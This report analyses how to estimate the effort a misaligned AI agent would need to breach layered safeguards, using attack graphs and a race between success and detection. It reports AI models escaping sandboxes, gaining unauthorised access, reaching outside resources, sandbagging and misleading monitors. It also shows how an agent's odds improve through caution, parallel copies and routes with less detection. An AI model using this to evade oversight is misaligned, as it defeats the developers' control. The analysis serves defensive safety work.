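# Estimating the Cost to a Misaligned AI Agent of Breaching Layered Safeguards

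## Layered safeguards, attack graphs and the question of cost

Breach effort is the effort an attacker would need to get past a set of protections. Security engineers have long estimated it for safes, passwords and computer networks. The same question now arises when the attacker is an AI system working inside the protections its own developer has put around it.

### Agents and hidden aims

This report concerns AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems that can adapt as they perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with their environment, pursuing goals with little or no human oversight. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses a simpler one: a system that uses external tools to perform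 goal-directed tasks for a user. Tools matter most for security. A chatbot without them can only produce text for a person to read, whereas a coding agent with access to a company's servers can delete a database. Agents are spreading quickly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links a growing number of incidents to immature safety practices around them.

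A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen by accident. First, developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system may generalize wrongly from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Saying that an agent has "aims" need not imply that it has an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define even a capability such as deception purely by observable outputs and their effects.

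The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" to mean any consequential action outside the agent's intended scope, including actions that follow instructions an outsider planted in a web page. The breach estimates discussed here cover only cases in which the unwanted aim is the agent's own.

A scheming agent also hides its misaligned aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. Definitions of scheming differ. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts any covert misalignment, including deliberate underperformance on tests. *SchemeArena* (2026) requires both deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. An agent that secretly passed confidential files to a newspaper for the public good would probably be scheming only under the first definition. The wider definition is more useful for estimating breach effort, since a barrier has to hold whatever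 the agent's goal is.

Developers do not need proof of a scheming agent to start planning for one. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) cites experiments in which models schemed after researchers gave them a misaligned goal, and preliminary evidence of scheming where researchers gave them none. These results come from controlled settings and do not show how often an agent would scheme in ordinary use. The stronger reason to plan is that the tests meant to rule out scheming are weak. Some models can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues also report that, in some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would bring restrictions. A dangerous tendency could therefore stay hidden until the model is already in use.

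### The layers and the argument for stacking them

A layer is one safeguard in a stack, and an agent's stack usually has six kinds of layer. Developers train the model to refuse harmful actions and to rank its operator's instructions above a stranger's. Automated checks examine the agent's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, and flag or block what looks dangerous. Permission limits confine the agent to the files, accounts and commands that its task requires. An isolated environment, or sandbox, separates the agent's workspace from the open internet and from the rest of the developer's machines. Human reviewers must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions before the agent carries them out. The last layer is the response to an alarm, in which staff or automatic rules withdraw the agent's access or shut it down.

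The Frontier Model Forum divides such controls into probabilistic and deterministic ones, a distinction that affects any estimate of cost. A classifier, a program trained to sort dangerous actions from harmless ones, is probabilistic. It catches some harmful actions and misses others, and its developer can measure its miss rate on a set of examples. A permission limit is deterministic. If it works as designed, it blocks the forbidden action every time, but if its code or settings contain a mistake, it may let the same action through every time. A miss rate of, say, 10% therefore describes a permission limit less naturally than it describes a classifier.

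Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) traces the idea to military planning, where a country that fears for its capital spreads its budget over early warning, armed forces and allies because the thousandth warhead adds far less protection than the tenth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with a "unitary model", which seeks one extremely dependable technique, and argues that AI safety has no such technique. Developers have largely adopted defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring.

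The usual argument for stacking is a multiplication. Suppose that an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions, that each must pass three layers, and that each layer misses 10% of what reaches it. The first layer lets 100 actions through. The second misses 10 of those, and the third misses 1. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer fails to stop, is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

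For any number of layers, one multiplies their separate miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents the argument this way and states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The product shrinks very fast as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example in which the probability of a safety failure is one in ten billion.

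All of this assumes that the layers fail independently. Two layers fail independently when learning that one has missed an action leaves the probability that the other misses it unchanged. If A stands for a miss by the first layer and B for a miss by the second, the condition is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

A third layer must satisfy the same condition for the actions that both of the others have missed. In the example above, the second layer must miss 10% of the 100 actions that got past the first, not just 10% of all 1,000, and those 100 may well be the better disguised ones.

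*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) illustrates the independence assumption with an example from ordinary software work, in which a reviewer catches a flaw that the developer overlooked, and a tester's attack exposes it if the reviewer misses it too. This works as long as the three do not share a blind spot. In OscarD's example, alarms, cameras and digital locks look like several layers but can fail together because they share one power supply. Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the joint miss rate. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as multiple layers of "independent safeguards". By that definition, a developer who claims defence in depth is also claiming that the safeguards are independent, which only measurement could establish.

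Even a barrier that is fully independent of its neighbour can fail too often, or act too late, to reduce the risk enough, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which treats protection barriers in general. For example, a human review of the log is independent of the automated check, but it is of little use if it happens a day after the agent has sent the files.

### From miss rates to effort

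Even a correct joint miss rate is not enough to estimate the cost of a breach to the agent, because that cost also depends on how many attempts the agent can make. At the 0.1% rate in the example, an agent free to make 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the first failed attempt led to a shutdown, the agent's overall chance would stay at 0.1%, even with the same layers and miss rates. To work out how many attempts the agent can make, a developer has to consider the attacker's resources as well as the safeguards.

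Computer security has called this comparison the work factor for half a century. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer described the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and listed five design principles he saw in it. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts how he and Michael Schroeder expanded that article into a tutorial the next year. The tutorial offers eight principles for computer protection and adds two from physical security, which it warns apply only imperfectly to computers. One of those two is the work factor, the principle of comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of a potential attacker.

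Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. A person typing one guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, so the password might be good enough against an intruder at a keyboard. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would finish in less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker as well as the protection.

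Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the method would apply widely. The effort of guessing a password can be calculated from the number of possible passwords, but many computer protections cannot be defeated by systematic trial. Against these, an attacker can only wait for an accidental hardware failure or search for an implementation error, and it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long either will take. The objection applies fully to the deterministic layers around an AI agent, because most of the effort of escaping a sandbox goes into finding a mistake that its builders do not know they made.

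The tutorial also mentions a second kind of cost, the risk of being caught. Some people, particularly in military security, wanted to keep the design of a protection secret, partly because secrecy might raise the cost of penetration, "especially the risk of detection". An intruder with plenty of time and computing power may still be unwilling to take that risk.

### Trees and graphs

Analysts who cannot estimate the cost of breaching a whole system at once can use attack trees to try to estimate it part by part. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the method to work by Weiss in 1991, which resembles the fault trees that engineers use to trace how a machine can break down. The name "attack tree" followed in 1998, though many writers credit it to a 1999 article by the security expert Bruce Schneier.

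A burglar wants to get into a locked building with two doors. In an attack tree, that goal is at the top, and the two doors are alternatives below it. The front door requires both a copied key and the alarm code, while the back door requires only cutting a padlock. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, calls a set of alternatives an OR node and a set of joint requirements an AND node. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. If the key costs $300, the code $200 and cutting the padlock $400, the front door costs $500 and the back door $400, so breaking in costs $400. Fitting a padlock that costs $2,000 to cut would raise the cost of breaking in by only $100, because the burglar would use the front door instead.

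An attack graph represents the same break-in as a map of positions. The burglar starts in the street, where one arrow leads to the lobby and another to the loading bay. From each of those, an arrow leads to the office with the safe. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an attack graph as a set of states, the possible moves between them, one or more starting states and a set of success states. An attack is any chain of moves from a starting state to a success state. Unlike an attack tree, which has a single goal and no loops, an attack graph may have several goals and may contain loops, for instance when an attacker repeats an unsuccessful action.

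For an AI agent, the starting state is the workspace the developer has assigned to it. Each arrow is a step that gives the agent a new privilege or position, and a chain of steps that ends at the goal is a route. The goal might be access to confidential data, or a copy of the agent running where nobody supervises it. Some layers guard a single arrow, as a padlock does. Others, such as an automated check on every action, apply to every arrow, which the picture of the two doors doesn't show.

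The analyst has to supply the numbers for either diagram. Schneier warns that the analyst may have forgotten an attack, and that the values in a tree change as attacks become easier and better information comes in. A forgotten attack can only make the calculated price of entry too high, because a third door that nobody drew either offers a cheaper way in or leaves the price unchanged. Schneier also insists that the tree is useful only with knowledge of the attacker's skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. That knowledge exists for burglars, at least roughly, but it is much less clear what it means for an AI agent to be rich or cautious.

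Kordy and colleagues explain that simple rules are enough to calculate cost and time up an attack tree, but that calculating the probability of a successful attack requires either extra assumptions, such as the mutual independence of all the basic actions, or a different method. An analyst who assumes independence here relies on the same assumption as the multiplication argument for layers.

Adding up the resources needed for each step along a route is easy, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought those amounts very hard to estimate. For an AI agent, even the right unit of measurement is not obvious, so it is unclear whether such a graph can produce a trustworthy estimate of breach effort, meaning the resources that an attacker spends before reaching the goal.

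## What counts as a cost to an AI agent

Around 1990, official computer security ratings were based on the safeguards built into a system. A buyer could not infer from a high rating how well the system would hold up under attack. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring the effort attackers spend before they break in. They borrowed the idea from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by the probability that it runs without failure for a given time. Their version describes a system by the probability that attackers spend a given amount of effort without breaching it.

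### Effort in place of time

Time is a suitable measure for reliability because a machine in use can always fail. It is less suitable for security, because a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak its protections are. For some attacks, duration isn't useful either. The chance that a bribe succeeds depends on its size, and a programmer who plants a hidden flaw during development has done the work before the system starts to operate. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treated effort as an indirect measure of many things, including money, elapsed time, the attacker's experience and ability, and practice on a system similar to the target.

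If E is the effort that the next breach requires, the security of the system is the function

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system is still intact after an attacker has spent e. In the simplest case, the chance of a breach in each further hour of effort stays constant, at a rate λ, and R(e) = exp(−λe). If a breach takes 100 hours on average, λ is 0.01 per hour. Even so, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting in within the first 10 hours, and about a 63% chance within 100.

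Whether anyone makes that effort depends on the reward. Littlewood and colleagues counted money, revenge and curiosity as rewards, and the consequences of detection as a negative reward. They also noted that owner and attacker judge the odds from different information, since the owner knows more about the system and the attacker knows which attacks are coming. A developer's estimate of breach effort can therefore differ from the agent's estimate, which is the one the agent would act on.

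An attacker who tries the most promising ideas first should make less progress with each further hour, while one who learns from failures should make more. These effects might roughly cancel, which would justify the constant rate, but Littlewood and colleagues had no data to check this. They also didn't know whether R(e) falls to zero as effort grows without limit, or when an attacker with finite resources gives up. They advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study. This advice doesn't suit AI developers well, because they most need estimates for the protections they expect to fail least often.

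### The parts of the cost

For an AI agent, effort has at least five parts: computation, elapsed time, the number of attempts, access and knowledge, and exposure.

Computation is the easiest cost to price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI developer's announcement of two new models, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. An agent that wrote 10 million tokens while looking for a way out would run up a bill of $400, plus a charge for what it read. A fast mode costs twice as much and speeds up the writing by up to 2.5 times. These prices keep falling, and the developer or a customer pays them, not the agent. Computation still constrains a misaligned agent, because an agent with a fixed allowance has to take tokens away from its assigned work, and unexplained usage may attract attention.

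Elapsed time matters less to an AI agent than to a person because a program does not tire. It matters when the agent may soon lose its chance because the session ends, a reviewer reaches the previous day's logs, or the developer replaces the model. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than most people would work without a break.

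The number of attempts is separate from the time taken, because an agent can spend a day preparing one attempt or make a thousand in a minute. Preparation often looks like ordinary work, but each attempt gives the automated checks another chance to raise an alarm.

How much work an agent still has to do to breach the safeguards depends on its access and knowledge. An outsider has to get in first, whereas a deployed agent starts with an account and working credentials. Sometimes a layer takes no effort to pass. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords has something valuable before any breach, and could sell it to another attacker.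 An AI agent keeps such knowledge only if its notes survive the session. If the developer erases its memory after every task, the agent has to start again, unless copies of it can leave messages for one another.

Exposure is the chance that overseers detect an attempt, together with what the agent loses if they do. The loss may be one blocked action or the end of the whole model. Detection may also come late, so an agent that gets past every live check may still be caught. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts after the event, and later widened the search to about 481 million. An incident from January 2026 came to light only in August.

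Only some of these parts can be converted into one another. The price of the fast mode gives an exchange rate between money and time, but no market sets a rate between an hour of computation and a 1% risk of shutdown, so that rate depends on what the agent wants.

### An attacker that cannot walk away

A human intruder attacking from outside can abandon a target that looks too dangerous, losing only the work already done, and then open a new account or choose another victim. Serious losses begin only when somebody connects the attack to a person. An AI agent's overseers, by contrast, control the machines it runs on. They can shut it down, restrict its permissions or retrain it to remove the unwanted aim, without first proving a case in court. They often also have a record of its written reasoning.

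The agent can decline to make an attempt, but declining is not always safe for it. If the developer plans to retire the model next month anyway, a shutdown today for an attempt takes away only a month. The same response by the developer may also be a heavy penalty for one agent and a trivial one for another, depending on their aims. An agent that only wants to finish its current task can lose only that task, while an agent with a long-term aim can lose every later opportunity, and retraining could remove the aim altogether.

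Detection also affects later models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic strengthened its containment and monitoring after the incidents, so a future model would face better barriers from the start. This is a cost to the present agent only if it cares what its successors can do.

### The race between success and detection

When detection ends the agent's chances, each attempt becomes one round of a race. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that overseers catch the agent and shut it down. With the remaining probability, 1 − s − d, nothing happens and the agent can try again. Call P the chance that success comes first. The agent either succeeds at once or returns to its starting point with the same chance P as before, so

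P = s + (1 − s − d)P,

and therefore

P = s/(s + d).

If s = 0.02 and d = 0.05, the chance of success before detection is 0.02/0.07, or about 29%. If the route consists of three such steps, the agent has to complete all three before being detected, and its chance falls to (0.02/0.07)³, or about 2.3%. An analyst who ignored detection would calculate only that, at 2% per attempt, a step takes 50 attempts on average and the route takes 150, which a program might finish in minutes.

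The agent's odds depend only on the ratio of s to d, so if both fall by half, the race takes longer but the odds stay the same. If the agent works more cautiously and both s and d drop to 0.01, its chance on each step rises from 29% to 50%. Better detection that doubles d from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the chance to about 17% on one step and about 0.5% on all three steps.

The formula assumes that s and d stay the same from one attempt to the next, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted. The agent may learn something from a failed attempt, which raises s, or it may have used up its best idea, which lowers s. A failed attempt may also make the overseers more watchful, which raises d.

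An agent that weighs its options would also compare what it can win with what it can lose. Let G be the gain from success and L the loss from detection, both measured against making no attempt. Leaving aside the cost of computation, the gamble on one step pays if s × G exceeds d × L, that is, if

G > (d/s) × L.

With the same numbers, d/s is 2.5, so the gain must be more than two and a half times the loss. On the three-step route, where the agent gains nothing until the end, it has about a 2.3% chance of succeeding and a 97.7% chance of being detected, so the gain must be about 42 times the loss. A developer can try to measure s and d, but nobody has a reliable way to measure G or L for an AI agent. If the agent expects to lose everything anyway, L is close to zero and even a small gain is enough.

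### When copies share one exposure

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, and their chance of success then depends on whether an alarm at one copy stops the others. Suppose ten copies try the same step with the probabilities above. If one alarm immediately stops all ten, the group has about the same 29% chance as a single copy and only reaches the outcome sooner. If each copy works for a different customer and an alarm at one never reaches the others, each copy succeeds or fails independently, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/7)¹⁰, or about 97%.

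A slow response lies between these cases. If 50 copies each make one attempt before anybody reacts, the chance of at least one alarm is about 92%, but the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

The 97% and 64% figures are correct only if the copies succeed or fail independently. Identical copies will often try the same idea and meet the same obstacle, so the true figures are probably lower. Littlewood and colleagues raised the same concern about human attackers. The simplest formula for several independent attackers adds up their efforts, so many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones. They called this naive, partly because different attackers may be choosing from the same small set of ideas.

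One copy's breach puts the other copies at risk when their overseers share alarms and respond to the model as a whole instead of to one session. Withdrawing or retraining a model affects every copy. A breach by one company's models can also lead to the detection of breaches by another's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The search found earlier breaches by Anthropic's models.

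### Cost and inclination

An agent must attempt a breach before it can succeed, and how often it tries is a separate question from how hard the breach is. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic studies models' inclination to try. Its researchers give a model a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox and place something outside that would help finish the task. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test comprises 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The prompts may stress urgency, but they neither ask the model to leave the sandbox nor authorise it to use anything outside. A hardened outer sandbox protects real systems.

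In the weakened-sandbox results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

These rates depend heavily on what the researchers count. 杨 reports that recent models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The newest models used outside resources without reasonable authorisation much less often, at rates of 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The first range is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a model tests its boundaries, while the rates of unauthorised use better indicate how often it goes on to do something harmful.

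The fall from 39% to 3.1% is mostly a change in what the models do with a way out. The researchers had weakened the barriers on purpose, so none of the differences between models should be read as a difference in the strength of the sandbox. The cost of a breach has probably fallen for the newer model as well, because a model that is better at finding flaws needs less effort to get out of a sandbox, even if it tries less often. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla found it roughly twice as productive as Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws in Firefox.

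Developers can influence the two quantities separately. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to the models and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%, although the sandbox was no harder to escape. By contrast, a check that examines each action before it runs also obstructs an agent that has decided to ignore the instructions.

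An AI agent may not breach a safeguard even when doing so would take little effort. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, the cost of reaching the internet was close to zero. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. It stayed within scope in the other 34, although it faced no barrier comparable to a locked sandbox.

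These percentages also don't carry over to ordinary work, where temptations are less frequent. In a September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure counts different actions from the 12.7% in the sandbox test and uses a different kind of denominator.

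A low rate is also weaker evidence about a scheming agent, which has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. An estimate of breach effort should therefore start from the assumption that the agent does try. The probability of an attempt belongs in a separate factor:

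P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure, with separate claims about hidden capabilities, misalignment and the mitigation of harm. It rates catastrophic harm as "likely" to be mitigated if it comes from known misalignment, and "somewhat likely" if it comes from misalignment that is unknown and pervasive.

### Agents that do not weigh exposure

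Deterrence works only on an agent that compares the gain with the loss. In its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic instead found what it called recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve their task even when this could lead to harm. They pursued no goal beyond the assigned exercise and did not try to hide what they had done. In an April 2026 report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise said the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals.

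The inequality G > (d/s) × L does not describe how a reckless agent chooses, because such an agent ignores L. Doubling the penalty for detection would not change the number of attempts. The race formula still applies, because cutting off the agent's access stops it even if it ignores the alarm. Live detection therefore protects against a reckless agent in a way that the prospect of a later review does not. The runs of 10 hours or more in Anthropic's incidents continued without such an interruption, so d was effectively zero while they lasted.

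Anthropic's checks only partly support the idea that a reckless agent is easier to detect because it hides nothing. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to classify the actions as causing no real harm.

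Information sometimes deterred a model when a threat would not have. Another model, Opus 4.7, went ahead with an attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It continued despite strong hints that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how concerning the 30% is, because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true.

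### A chance within a budget

A single price, such as "$20,000 to breach the sandbox", cannot express all this. Even the average effort needed for a breach may be infinite. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a sandbox has no exploitable flaw, and that otherwise the agent has a constant chance per hour of breaching it and takes 100 hours on average. The overall average is infinite because unlimited effort might fail, which would wrongly suggest that the sandbox is safe. A developer can instead use the chance of a breach within 100 hours, which is 0.7 × 63%, or about 44%.

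A more useful estimate gives the chance of success within a stated budget, for an agent with stated access and knowledge, and under a stated response to alarms. For a limit of n attempts, the race formula becomes

P(n) = s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)ⁿ].

With s = 0.02 and d = 0.05, an agent has about a 15% chance of completing one step within 10 attempts and about a 25% chance within 30. Raising the limit to 300 attempts adds only about three percentage points, because by then the agent has almost certainly either succeeded or lost its access.

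## How an attack graph turns single steps into a total effort

The race formula covers one step, or a chain of steps that an agent must complete in order. Most systems offer several routes with steps of very different difficulty, and an attacker may switch routes partway. In the mid-1990s, researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, worked out how to combine the difficulty of single steps into an average difficulty for a whole system. They then tested the method for more than a year on a computer network in ordinary use.

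### The privilege graph

A privilege graph is an attack graph in which each node stands for a set of privileges, such as those of an ordinary user or a system administrator. An arrow from X to Y means that someone with X's privileges can gain Y's. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, point out that such an arrow need not represent a mistake. If Anna lets Boris use her account, and Boris lets Clara use his, then Clara can reach Anna's files although Anna never agreed to that. An AI agent that works through an employee's account can gain access in the same way.

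Each arrow follows the constant-rate model of Littlewood and colleagues, with its own success rate λ. The chance that the step succeeds within an effort e is

P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe),

so the mean effort for the step is 1/λ. A step with a rate of 0.05 takes 20 units of effort on average. The unit can be an hour of work or a dollar of computation, as long as it is the same for every arrow on the map.

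Some attacks take minutes to prepare and then months of waiting, while others need long preparation but succeed immediately. Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche therefore calculate effort and time separately in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*. In their worked example, an ordinary user could reach a certain account in one direct step, which took a week on average. Across the whole graph, the average was 0.31 weeks, or about two days, mainly because of a chain of six easier steps through other people's privileges. An administrator who looked only at the direct step would have overestimated the time by a factor of about three.

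### One map, three attackers

To combine the steps, an analyst has to assume something about how the attacker chooses among them. Ortalo and colleagues compare three assumptions:

- **Shortest path:** the attacker knows the whole map and takes the route with the lowest total mean effort.
- **Memoryless:** at each new position, the attacker considers only the steps that lead on from there, and never goes back.
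- **Total memory:** the attacker remembers every step passed over earlier and can still try it.

For the second and third assumptions, the average comes from a recursion. Let M(k) be the mean effort to security failure from position k, meaning the average effort the attacker still needs to reach the target. Then

M(k) = E(k) + Σ P(k→i) × M(i),

where E(k) = 1/Σ λ(k→i) is the mean effort before any of the available steps succeeds, and P(k→i) = λ(k→i) × E(k) is the chance that the step to position i succeeds first. At the target itself, M is zero. With total memory, a "position" is the full set of privileges the attacker has collected so far.

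Suppose an AI agent starts in its assigned workspace and wants to reach a store of confidential data. It has two routes, with invented rates:

| Route | Step | Layer in the way | Rate | Mean effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Workspace to a wider account | Permission limit | 0.1 | 10 |
| One | Wider account to the data | Human review | 0.01 | 100 |
| Two | Workspace to a machine outside the sandbox | Isolated environment | 0.05 | 20 |
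| Two | Outside machine to the data | Permission limit | 0.02 | 50 |

Route one costs 110 units on average and route two costs 70, so the shortest-path figure is 70.

A memoryless agent begins with two possible steps, whose rates add up to 0.15. One of them succeeds after 1/0.15, or 6.7 units on average. With probability 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, it is the step to the wider account, and the agent then faces the human review, which takes another 100 units. With probability one third, it is the step out of the sandbox, which leaves 50 units. The mean effort is

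6.7 + 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 50 = 90.

An agent with total memory doesn't have to stay with the human review. After gaining the wider account, it can still try to leave the sandbox. One calculates its average from the end backwards:

- With both the wider account and the outside machine, the two last steps have a combined rate of 0.03, so the agent needs 33.3 units.
- With only the wider account, the open steps have rates of 0.01 and 0.05. One of them succeeds after 16.7 units on average, and with probability 5/6 it is the sandbox step, which leaves 33.3 units. The total is 44.4.
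- With only the outside machine, the open steps have rates of 0.02 and 0.1. The same reasoning gives 8.3 + 5/6 × 33.3, or 36.1 units.

From the start, the mean effort is therefore

6.7 + 2/3 × 44.4 + 1/3 × 36.1 = 48.3.

An extra route can raise the memoryless figure, even though it gives the agent another way in. If route two were the only route, all three agents would need 70 units. Adding route one raises the memoryless average to 90, because the memoryless agent tends to take route one's easy first step and then faces its hard second one. The total-memory figure falls to 48.3, and the shortest-path figure stays at 70. Ortalo and colleagues show that a new route always lowers the total-memory figure but can raise or lower the memoryless one.

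They also reject the assumption that real attackers take the shortest path. An attacker would need every privilege on the attack graph to draw all of it, and an attacker with those privileges wouldn't need the graph. This argument is weaker for an AI agent that helps maintain its own environment, because the agent may be able to read much of the configuration without having the privileges described there.

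### Elapsed effort and total spending

An agent with total memory needs 48.3 units, less than the 70 that the better route takes, even though it doesn't know in advance which route is better. This is possible only because it works on every open step at once. Dacier and colleagues compare the attacker to somebody in a maze with transparent doors, who sets a tool to work on one lock and tries others while waiting. The 48.3 units therefore measure elapsed effort, like hours on a clock.

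In the example, two steps are open at every moment until the agent reaches the data, so its total effort is 2 × 48.3, or about 97 units. The memoryless agent also starts by working on two steps at once, and its total is also about 97 units, but this match is a coincidence of the rates in the example. The agent that knows the map needs only 70 units.

This difference matters for an AI that can run many copies. The developer should compare a token budget with total effort, and the time until somebody reads the logs with elapsed effort. Running copies in parallel doesn't always waste effort. If ten doors each take 100 units on average and ten copies work on one door each, the first door opens after 10 units on average. By then the copies have spent 100 units between them, the same as a single copy would have spent on a single door. When routes are longer, the copies also spend effort on steps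 along routes they never finish.

The agent can also succeed well before the average of 48.3. At the same rates, it has about a 7% chance of reaching the data within 10 units of elapsed effort and a 22% chance within 20.

### Thirteen months in Toulouse

Ortalo and colleagues tested the measures on a network of more than a hundred workstations, with about 700 users and one shared file system. For 13 months, from June 1995 to the end of July 1996, their program searched the file system daily for 13 common kinds of vulnerability, such as easily guessed passwords and files that the wrong people could change. This produced 385 privilege graphs, one for each day. The researchers assumed the attacker was an insider with the minimum privileges of any registered user. They chose two targets, the account with unlimited powers over the system and the group of system administrators.

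The researchers gave every vulnerability one of four success rates, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and called these levels "rather arbitrary". They didn't need exact values because they wanted to know whether the measures moved in the right direction when the system changed. They didn't ask users to fix the vulnerabilities, since the network held no critical information and many of the weaknesses existed for users' convenience.

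On October 18, 1995, one user opened a sensitive file to everybody. This lowered the total-memory figure by 27% for the first target and 5% for the second. The memoryless figure fell by 8% for the first target but rose by 13% for the second. In a more extreme case on August 24, one user's settings gave nearly 600 other users a means of attack. The number of paths to the second target rose by 3,445, yet the memoryless figure more than doubled, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the target had become safer.

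The other simple measures were not much better as alarms. The shortest path changed only three times across both targets, so it did not reflect most of what happened. The number of paths changed often, but many of the changes hardly affected the effort an attacker would need. Ortalo and colleagues preferred the total-memory figure, which fell after every new weakness for which they could calculate it. But they could calculate it only when there were relatively few paths, which left very large gaps in the record for the second target, including the day of the 3,445 new paths.

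An attacker with total memory may hold any combination of the privileges on the map, so 40 privileges allow about a trillion possible positions. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 kinds of attack graph, describes two basic designs. Each node represents the state of the whole network in the first design, and a single condition, such as control of one account, in the second. The second design keeps the map small, but it has no natural way to represent the attacker's history or the fact that an earlier alarm has made the overseers more watchful.

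Listing all the routes doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) describes a method that first removes the parts of a graph irrelevant to the target, but the number of remaining paths can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

Simulation avoids both problems. The analyst draws a random effort for every arrow from its exponential distribution, finds the route with the least total effort, and repeats this several thousand times. The average of the results approaches the total-memory figure, because an attacker who tries every open step at once arrives by whichever route finishes first. Finding the route with the least effort is quick and doesn't require a list of all routes. The analyst can also use the same runs to estimate how often the attacker succeeds within a given amount of effort.

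### Adding up costs in an attack tree

Attack trees are simpler and give each step a fixed amount of effort. For the agent with two routes, Schneier's rules give min(10 + 100, 20 + 50) = 70, the same total as the shortest path.

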